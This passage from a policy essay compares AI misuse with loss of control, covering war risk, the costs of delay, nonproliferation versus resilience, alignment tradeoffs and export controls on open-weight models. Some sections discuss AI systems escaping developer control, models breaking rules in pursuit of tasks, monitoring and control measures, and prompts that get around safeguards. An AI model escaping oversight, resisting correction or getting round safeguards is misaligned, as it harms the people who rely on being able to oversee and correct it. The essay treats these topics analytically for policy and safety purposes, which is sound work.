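Recent surveys suggest that many experts would agree with Christiano that the risk is too high. Among practitioners who gave both an estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe and the level they considered acceptable, 61% put the risk at or above that level. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. But a limit of 1% is hard to enforce when nobody can show whether a system's risk is 0.9% or 9%. A government would have to specify what evidence a developer must provide and decide who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear.

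### Disasters with no single cause

Besides misuse and loss of control, Barak describes three other ways AI could turn out badly: power could become concentrated in a few people's hands, world power could shift towards authoritarian countries, or many smaller problems could combine into a "hot mess". He considers the hot mess the most likely of the five if AI does turn out badly.

In his example, people blame AI for heavy job losses, and public opposition slows the building of data centres. Companies short of computing power reserve it for their most profitable customers, which increases inequality. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The American government panics and withholds new models from the public, so the most capable systems are used only inside AI companies and for national security. China gives up open-source models and starts its own secret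 programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

Comparing misuse with loss of control would miss most of the harm in this scenario. The attack would count as misuse with a low death toll, but the worst harm comes from a war that neither category covers, and that war follows partly from the government's response to misuse. Adding up risks separately works badly when one event makes another more likely. Suppose a small attack kills 1,000 people but adds one percentage point to the chance of a war that would kill 100 million. The attack then causes a million expected deaths from war, a thousand times its direct toll.

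Barak is less worried about misuse and loss of control than many researchers are. He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, though he is less sure about biological weapons. He thinks misalignment in current models is limited, because even when they break rules, their behavior relates to the task they were given. The Hugging Face incident fits that description, but it also shows such behavior can do serious damage. He accepts that more dangerous behavior could emerge as models improve, but expects warning signs if it does.

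His account also suggests a limit to the common claim, because restricting access to AI can reduce misuse while concentrating power, and making AI widely available can do the opposite. He has an interest in this debate, since OpenAI sells AI to the public, though he writes that the opinions are his own. His "hot mess" is hard to test because almost any combination of bad events would fit it. It is still a useful check on a two-risk calculation, because an assessor can trace the consequences of each event to see whether it could cause a larger disaster.

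### War between rivals and benefits lost through delay

War is the largest danger that a comparison of misuse and loss of control leaves out. Rendall and colleagues give three ways an AI race could make war more likely. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a country falling behind might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Rivals can't count AI abilities as they count planes or missiles, so both could enter a war expecting to win it. And a country that feared its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first.

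They also see reasons to doubt that last possibility. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China risking nuclear war over a rival's computer research. But the United States did risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself could make leaders more willing to do so again. The race could also worsen tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 54% of practitioners thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China.

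War belongs in the calculation as a separate row. If a nuclear war would kill a billion people, raising its probability by 0.06 percentage points would cancel frontier-first's entire gain on misuse in the example. The assessor also has to avoid counting the same war twice. A list of possible precursors of existential risk by the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) includes a comment expressing doubt about whether wars caused by AI belong under AI or under a separate heading.

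The comparison also leaves out the benefits of AI and the harm of delaying them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists possible gains from rapid progress that include over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. If AI could give everyone ten more years of life, people who died during a delay would miss those years.

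About 60 million people die each year, so a one-year delay would lose roughly 600 million years of life at most, or ten years per death. In the example, frontier-first adds two percentage points of extinction risk. If the 8 billion people alive today have 40 years left on average, that is an expected loss of 6.4 billion years of life, about as much as eleven years of delay. Counting future generations as well would make the loss from extinction much larger.

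This doesn't automatically favor a frontier-first strategy. Frontier research could discover a treatment sooner, but patients benefit only when hospitals adopt it, and Ding's history of earlier technologies suggests that adoption often takes longer than invention. An assessor has to estimate which strategy would bring a particular benefit to people sooner, and by how many years.

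## Choosing measures when the two risks pull apart

Whichever strategy a government chooses, it also has to choose safety measures. Some measures reduce both misuse and loss of control, but others reduce one and can increase the other. A government that acts only on the risk it worries about most may therefore end up less safe overall.

### Seven measures compared

The table sorts the main measures by their likely effect on each risk. Nobody has measured most of these effects, so the entries are judgements about whether a measure raises or lowers a risk, not by how much.

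| Measure | Misuse | Loss of control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security for model weights | Lower, because thieves can't copy a restricted model and strip its safeguards | Lower, because the same barriers make it harder for an AI system to copy itself out | Lowers both |
| Staged release to defenders | Lower, because defenders can repair systems before attackers get the same ability | Little change, because the developer already runs the model internally | Lowers misuse only |
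| Limits on open weights | Lower for criminals, but possibly higher for whoever controls the strongest closed models | Uncertain, because there are fewer copies beyond recall but also fewer outside researchers studying them | Can trade one for the other |
| Chip export controls | Slightly lower, because fewer developers can train strong models, though existing models still run on a few chips | Lower if the leader spends a longer lead on precautions, higher if rivalry becomes more hostile | Can trade one for the other |
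| Stronger public defenses | Lower, because fewer attacks succeed | Somewhat lower, because an escaped agent meets the same defenses | Lowers both |
| Slower frontier development | Lower if followers slow down too, because dangerous abilities arrive later | Lower, because researchers have longer to study each generation | Lowers both on that condition |
| Alignment research | Often higher, because an obedient system also obeys malicious users | Lower, because the system is less likely to act against its operators | Trades one for the other, with exceptions |

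Securing model weights and strengthening public defenses are good places to start, because they help against whichever risk turns out to be larger and don't require an agreement with a rival. But securing weights doesn't stop distillation, which copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, and public defenses would do little against an AI system far more capable than the defenders.

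Slowing frontier development can increase the risk of misuse if followers don't slow down too. Suppose a frontier model with a new hacking ability is due in January and an open-weight equivalent in June. If the frontier developer waits until April, attackers still get the ability in June, but defenders have two months' warning instead of five. If the open-weight developer depends on distilling the frontier model, its release is delayed as well and defenders lose no warning time. The frontier developer could also finish on time and give the model only to defenders, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. That would preserve the warning but wouldn't slow frontier development.

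Chip controls could raise or lower the risk of losing control of AI. In the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4 give a 50% chance of disaster. If chip controls double the lead and enmity stays the same, the chance falls to zero. If enmity also doubles, the chance is 50% again, and if enmity rises to 1, the chance is 60%.

### The case for holding dangerous AI back

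The main dispute over misuse is how hard governments should try to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would abuse them. Hendrycks and colleagues propose nonproliferation, modeled on the controls that keep enriched uranium from terrorists. They would control chips, model weights and public access to dangerous abilities.

Sellers of advanced chips would need a licence that names the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still where the owner said they were. A chip can also estimate its own location from the time signals take to reach it from several known points. The estimate is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country, so a smuggled chip could switch itself off.

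Hendrycks and colleagues want model weights to be secure enough to stop well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees. They don't call for security against the most capable governments, because that could take years and would drive away foreign researchers, including the many Chinese nationals at American AI companies. They worry more about publication than about theft by a rival power, since published weights are available to everyone, so they suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the abilities of an expert virologist.

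Developers would protect public AI services with layered safeguards. They would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter questions and answers, and interrupt a model when its internal activity relates to weapons. A virologist with a legitimate need could get fuller access after an identity check. Governments would test the safeguards, and the law would presume a developer partly responsible if somebody used its model to cause great harm.

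All this depends heavily on the ban on publication. Safeguards on a hosted service don't restrict anyone who can download an equally capable model, and chip controls can't cover every small computer that could run it. The ban also needs a usable definition of an expert virologist. OpenAI's o3 beat most virology experts on written questions in 2025, so open-weight models may by now have crossed the line if the standard is written questions, but they may not have if it is success in a real laboratory.

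### Using the time before an ability spreads

Toner replied to Hendrycks and colleagues that nobody can keep a given AI capability from spreading for long, because matching it keeps getting cheaper. She also disagrees with supporters of open models who think the argument ends once they have shown that restrictions will fail, because the danger remains and somebody has to prepare for it.

Toner proposes instead using the adaptation buffer to strengthen defenses before the ability spreads. For hacking, a government could help power companies rework their security, get new defensive tools into common software, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, it could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring, and fund vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses. Toner says she isn't an expert in either field and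 offers these examples to illustrate scale, not as a complete list.

She gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay wide access, for instance by keeping the newest models private for a few months. The other is to forecast dangerous abilities earlier. If forecasters see an ability coming six months before frontier models have it, and open-weight models follow five months later, defenders have eleven months to prepare instead of five. Forecasting doesn't require restricting anyone, but a false alarm would waste money and make the next warning less credible.

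The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Toner accepts short delays, and the April 2025 version of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues calls nonproliferation "not a permanent solution to malicious use". Like Toner, they would use the time to protect infrastructure and stockpile equipment. Toner suspects that many people who call for nonproliferation to prevent terrorism are at least as worried about AI takeover, but think terrorism sounds more respectable. In her experience, they often turn out to want a delay of a year or two. A government should find out which danger its advisers have in mind, because the right measures depend on the danger.

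### Resilience and state power

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, put less weight on delay and more on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it has these features:

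- It restricts an activity before anyone has shown that the harm will happen.
- It burdens people who aren't causing the harm, such as a company whose product somebody else might misuse.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order.

They don't rule out such action, but they want a stronger justification for it. They expect the powers to grow because people will get around the first restrictions. A government that starts by restricting chips may go on to restrict open weights, then hosted services, and eventually require approval for each new model. They ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop. This demand is fair, but it applies only partly to Hendrycks and colleagues, who draw a line at particular abilities and prefer liability to licences.

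The American government's attempt to restrict encryption shows the harm such controls can do. The government limited exports, proposed giving itself access to private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the public has also accepted lasting increases in government power, as when dynamite attacks led to more FBI surveillance.

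Advocates of resilience draw their best evidence from software. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find flaws at a scale no person can match. Defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, so the tools mostly strengthened security. But the early internet went through a painful period in which 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. A similar period of trial and error with engineered diseases might be harder for a society to recover from than a week without online shopping.

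For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic biology, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would work whether or not an attacker used AI. They also restrict laboratories and suppliers that have done nothing wrong, so resilience has some of the drawbacks that the essay attributes to nonproliferation. But it gives the state less control over what people may publish than nonproliferation does.

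Their case for resilience is weakest in its reliance on government. Resilience needs money from legislators and cooperation among agencies, hospitals, utilities and small firms, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American federal government isn't known for being good at this. Restricting a few AI companies is much easier, but they warn that a government relying on restriction alone would be badly exposed if one technical breakthrough made strong models cheap to train.

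### How much a delay is worth

A simple calculation shows why delay and defense need each other. Suppose that defenders repair a fixed share of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, and that attackers get the new ability when the buffer ends. With invented repair rates, these shares of systems would still be vulnerable at that point:

| Repaired each month | After 4 months | After 8 months |
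|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% |
| 20% | 41% | 17% |

Doubling the buffer and doubling the repair rate help about equally, and doing both helps far more than doing either alone. If nobody repairs anything, the buffer achieves nothing. A government can therefore compare the two approaches by what each would require. Extending the buffer by four months might require a ban on publishing a certain kind of model, while faster repairs might require paying hospitals to replace old equipment.

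The usefulness of a delay probably differs between fields. Software companies can release a fix in days, so a delay of a few months is useful against hacking. A new vaccine or a national stockpile may take years, so a short delay is worth less in biology and a long one is worth more. But years of delay would require the most intrusive controls. Where defenses are slow to build, starting on them before the dangerous ability appears makes more sense than relying on a delay.

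### Why adaptation may fail against loss of control

Toner explicitly leaves loss of control out of her argument. Her strategy of adapting over time is a version of how societies usually respond to technologies that put more power into the wrong hands, a problem they have long experience with. She is much less confident that it would work for machines more capable than people, which societies have never had to deal with.

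Another reason for doubt is that there may be no buffer against loss of control. A terrorist has to wait until a frontier ability becomes available, and defenders can use that time to prepare. But the danger of a system escaping its developer's control begins with the first system able to escape, perhaps before its release. An escaped system could also change its methods as defenders changed theirs.

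Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reach a similar conclusion. Misuse depends on people's motives, their access to AI and other resources, and how well they are monitored, all of which governments can influence. But if a system escapes human control with the goal of overcoming humanity and the power to do it, society by assumption can't stop it. They think society has more influence if control erodes gradually.

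Adaptation still has some value here. Forecasting can give developers time to prepare before they train a risky system, and repaired networks would make it harder for a weaker agent to survive outside its operators' control. But in the most severe cases, the important work has to be done before the system exists.

Some nonproliferation measures may therefore work better against loss of control than against misuse. Toner considers chip controls useless for stopping somebody with eight graphics chips in a basement, but more realistic for limiting how many developers can build the huge clusters that frontier training currently needs. Chip controls might also help governments check whether a rival is keeping an agreement on advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues would also have developers cut their most capable systems off from outside networks, limit the systems' hacking ability, and have people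 and other AI systems monitor them. They acknowledge that competition would tempt developers to neglect these measures, because each takes time or computing power.

### AI that obeys its user

Alignment research can reduce the risk of losing control of AI while increasing the risk of misuse. AI that reliably does what its operator wants is less likely to escape control, but also more useful to an operator who wants to do harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that someone trying to seize power could hardly carry out a plan of many steps with an unreliable system.

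Aligning an AI system does not by definition make it easier to misuse. A system aligned with one government might ignore everybody else's interests, but a system aligned with everyone's interests would not harm anyone for its owner's benefit. A system can also be aligned enough to make a takeover unlikely without being obedient enough for every kind of misuse. Another might be obedient enough to help with one disastrous attack but still likely to turn on its operators later.

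How a system is aligned also affects both risks. One form of alignment fixes a system's goals to match what its makers want now, and another updates the goals as the makers' wishes change. A system with fixed goals is harder for a later owner to misuse, but it may become misaligned as its makers' wishes change. A system with updated goals stays under control, but it serves whoever controls it, including someone who wants to misuse it.

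In practice, the methods that make a model safe can also make it dangerous in different hands. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine several.

In representation engineering, researchers find the internal activity associated with a trait such as honesty, then add that pattern while the model runs. Somebody could add a different pattern to make the model less honest or more willing to seek power, so the method doesn't escape the tradeoff between misuse and loss of control. Using the method requires access to the model's internals, which normally only the developer has, unless the developer has published the weights.

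Learning from feedback can also help attackers. In the standard version, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. A simpler version, direct preference optimisation, skips the second model. Constitutional AI uses feedback from a language model instead of people. All three can train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, but helpfulness and honesty are useful to an attacker too. Training for harmlessness makes misuse harder, but users keep finding prompts that get around it, and a little further training can undo it. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that the method could make harmful systems easier to train.

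A corrigible system lets people correct it, which is one of the most direct protections against loss of control. Corrigibility also makes misuse easier, because anyone who gains the power to correct the system can give it a new purpose. A system that resisted such changes would be harder to misuse but also harder to stop.

Robustness research is the best candidate for avoiding the tradeoff. It aims to keep a system's behaviour stable despite unfamiliar situations or deceptive prompts, without giving anyone a new way to choose its goals. For example, a robust model that refuses to help with a weapon keeps refusing when someone tries to trick it. But a perfectly robust system with badly chosen goals might also resist efforts to improve them, so robustness helps most when the goals are already good.

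Control methods are promising too, though harder to put into practice. They are meant to prevent serious harm even if a system is misaligned, for instance by monitoring what it does and limiting its permissions. A monitor can stop an agent from attacking a hospital's network whether the idea came from the agent or its user. But it offers little protection against the developer that runs it, or a government that has taken over the developer.

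None of this is a reason to abandon alignment research. A method that lowers the chance of a loss-of-control catastrophe by one percentage point but raises the chance of a misuse catastrophe by four still saves lives in expectation if loss of control would kill more than four times as many people as misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that researchers assess how each new method could be misused, and that developers test whether their own staff and thieves, as well as customers, could misuse their systems.

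They expect that governance measures will less often reduce one risk while raising the other. Slowing a race, requiring outside risk assessments, clarifying liability and checking customers' identities may each reduce both risks, or reduce one without clearly raising the other. But Kapoor and Narayanan's warning applies to some of these measures. A government that gains the power to approve every model also gains power over who may use the strongest ones, and it could use them maliciously itself.

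### Where export controls can affect open-weight models

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Khawam thinks export controls can still work, but only at chokepoints where a government can still intervene. Possible chokepoints are the chips used for training, hosted access to a model, and the decision to publish it.

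The June order against Anthropic used hosted access. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Commerce Department relied on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule that lets it tell a company that specific exports need a licence. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Open or Closed* describes this as the first time the government had put export controls on a frontier model itself, not only on the chips it depends on. The legal basis is uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that existing rules don't treat potential access to controlled technology as a release of it.

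Anthropic could comply because it ran the models on servers it controlled. If the models had been open-weight, the government would have had no service to suspend. But the restriction lasted less than three weeks, and Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, says it was reversed partly because comparable abilities were available elsewhere.

An American export rule from January 2025, no longer in force, controlled the most advanced closed models but excluded open weights, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this gap, which left most open AI development outside the controls. Under such a rule, a developer could avoid needing a licence by publishing the model's weights.

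A licence requirement before publication would close the gap for American developers but would face a constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights as speech, but still classify limits on open release as a prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before publication. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether the First Amendment protects weights and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. Compulsory testing would be a milder step. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. Open-weight models need to be tested before release, while the developer can still withhold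 them.

American law has much less influence over the models that matter most here. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Beijing could restrict them, and Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that it was apparently considering export restrictions. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks China's leaders haven't yet decided how to balance openness against control. Xi Jinping endorsed both in the same speech in July, and Chinese developers have kept releasing open-weight models.

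Washington could instead punish the companies behind Chinese models or those that host them. A September essay in Lawfare reports that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations warned against broad restrictions on open models. Penalties might reduce the income that pays for the next model. They would also take useful tools away from law-abiding firms, and criminals who already had a copy of a model could keep using it. An essay in Just Security says that export controls on open models would do little about misuse at home.

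The remaining option is to restrict chips, which a developer needs before it has anything to publish. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an American rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Those companies could previously use restricted chips this way without importing them. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for some American-owned customers.

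The Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, considers computing power China's main weakness in AI and cites leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek who have described chip shortages as a major constraint. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees that chip export controls limit Chinese computing power but points out that DeepSeek still released highly competitive open-weight models, partly by using its chips more efficiently. Both can be right, because a chip shortage may slow a developer without stopping it. An assessor should therefore credit chip controls with delaying the next model, but not with protecting against models that people can already download.

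Policy may also change before anybody can measure the delay. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes American technology controls as facing a choice between a bargain with China and firm enforcement. Companies have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic, which competes with open-weight developers, has proposed tighter chip controls, action against large-scale copying and compulsory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) calls Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies.

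### Signs that a choice is going wrong

A shrinking buffer between closed and open-weight models is one of the easier signs to track. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warned that this leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, cited in *Beyond the Binary* (2026), put the lag at 5 to 22 months depending on the task. That estimate measured different abilities, so combining it with AISI's figures would overstate how certain the decline is.

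A single new model's lag behind the frontier can also be misleading, because the model can still add to misuse. AISI and its American counterpart CAISI found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, was well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, although it beat the older GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards also failed to block requests for help with attacks. The lag becomes alarming when it is shorter than the time defenders need. If hospitals take nine months to repair serious flaws and open-weight models catch up with the frontier in five, a government has to speed up the repairs or lengthen the lag by four months.

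Repairs can fall behind even when the buffer stays the same size. If AI tools find 1,000 serious flaws a month and software owners fix 600, the backlog grows by 400 a month. More money for finding flaws would make the backlog grow faster unless some of it paid for fixing them.

A government with a nonproliferation policy should watch the growth of its own powers. An emergency order with no end date is a bad sign, especially if officials extend it to more models without showing that the first restriction prevented any harm. Another bad sign is a control on a specific ability that stays in force after anyone can download a model with that ability. By then, the control mostly burdens people who obey the law.

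If alignment work makes each new model more reliable at following instructions but no better at resisting malicious ones, developers are reducing the risk of loss of control while raising the risk of misuse. Tests should measure both abilities, and testers should repeat them on a version whose safeguards they have tried to remove, since an attacker would want that version.

In a race, the most worrying sign is a developer cutting safety tests to match a rival. Shorter testing alone doesn't prove this, because automation can make the same tests faster. The evidence is stronger if a developer drops tests, denies outside evaluators the access they had before, or loosens a safety threshold after a model has failed it. The timing matters too. A government could require developers to publish their testing plans before training ends, so outsiders could see whether a plan changed in the week after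 a competitor's launch.
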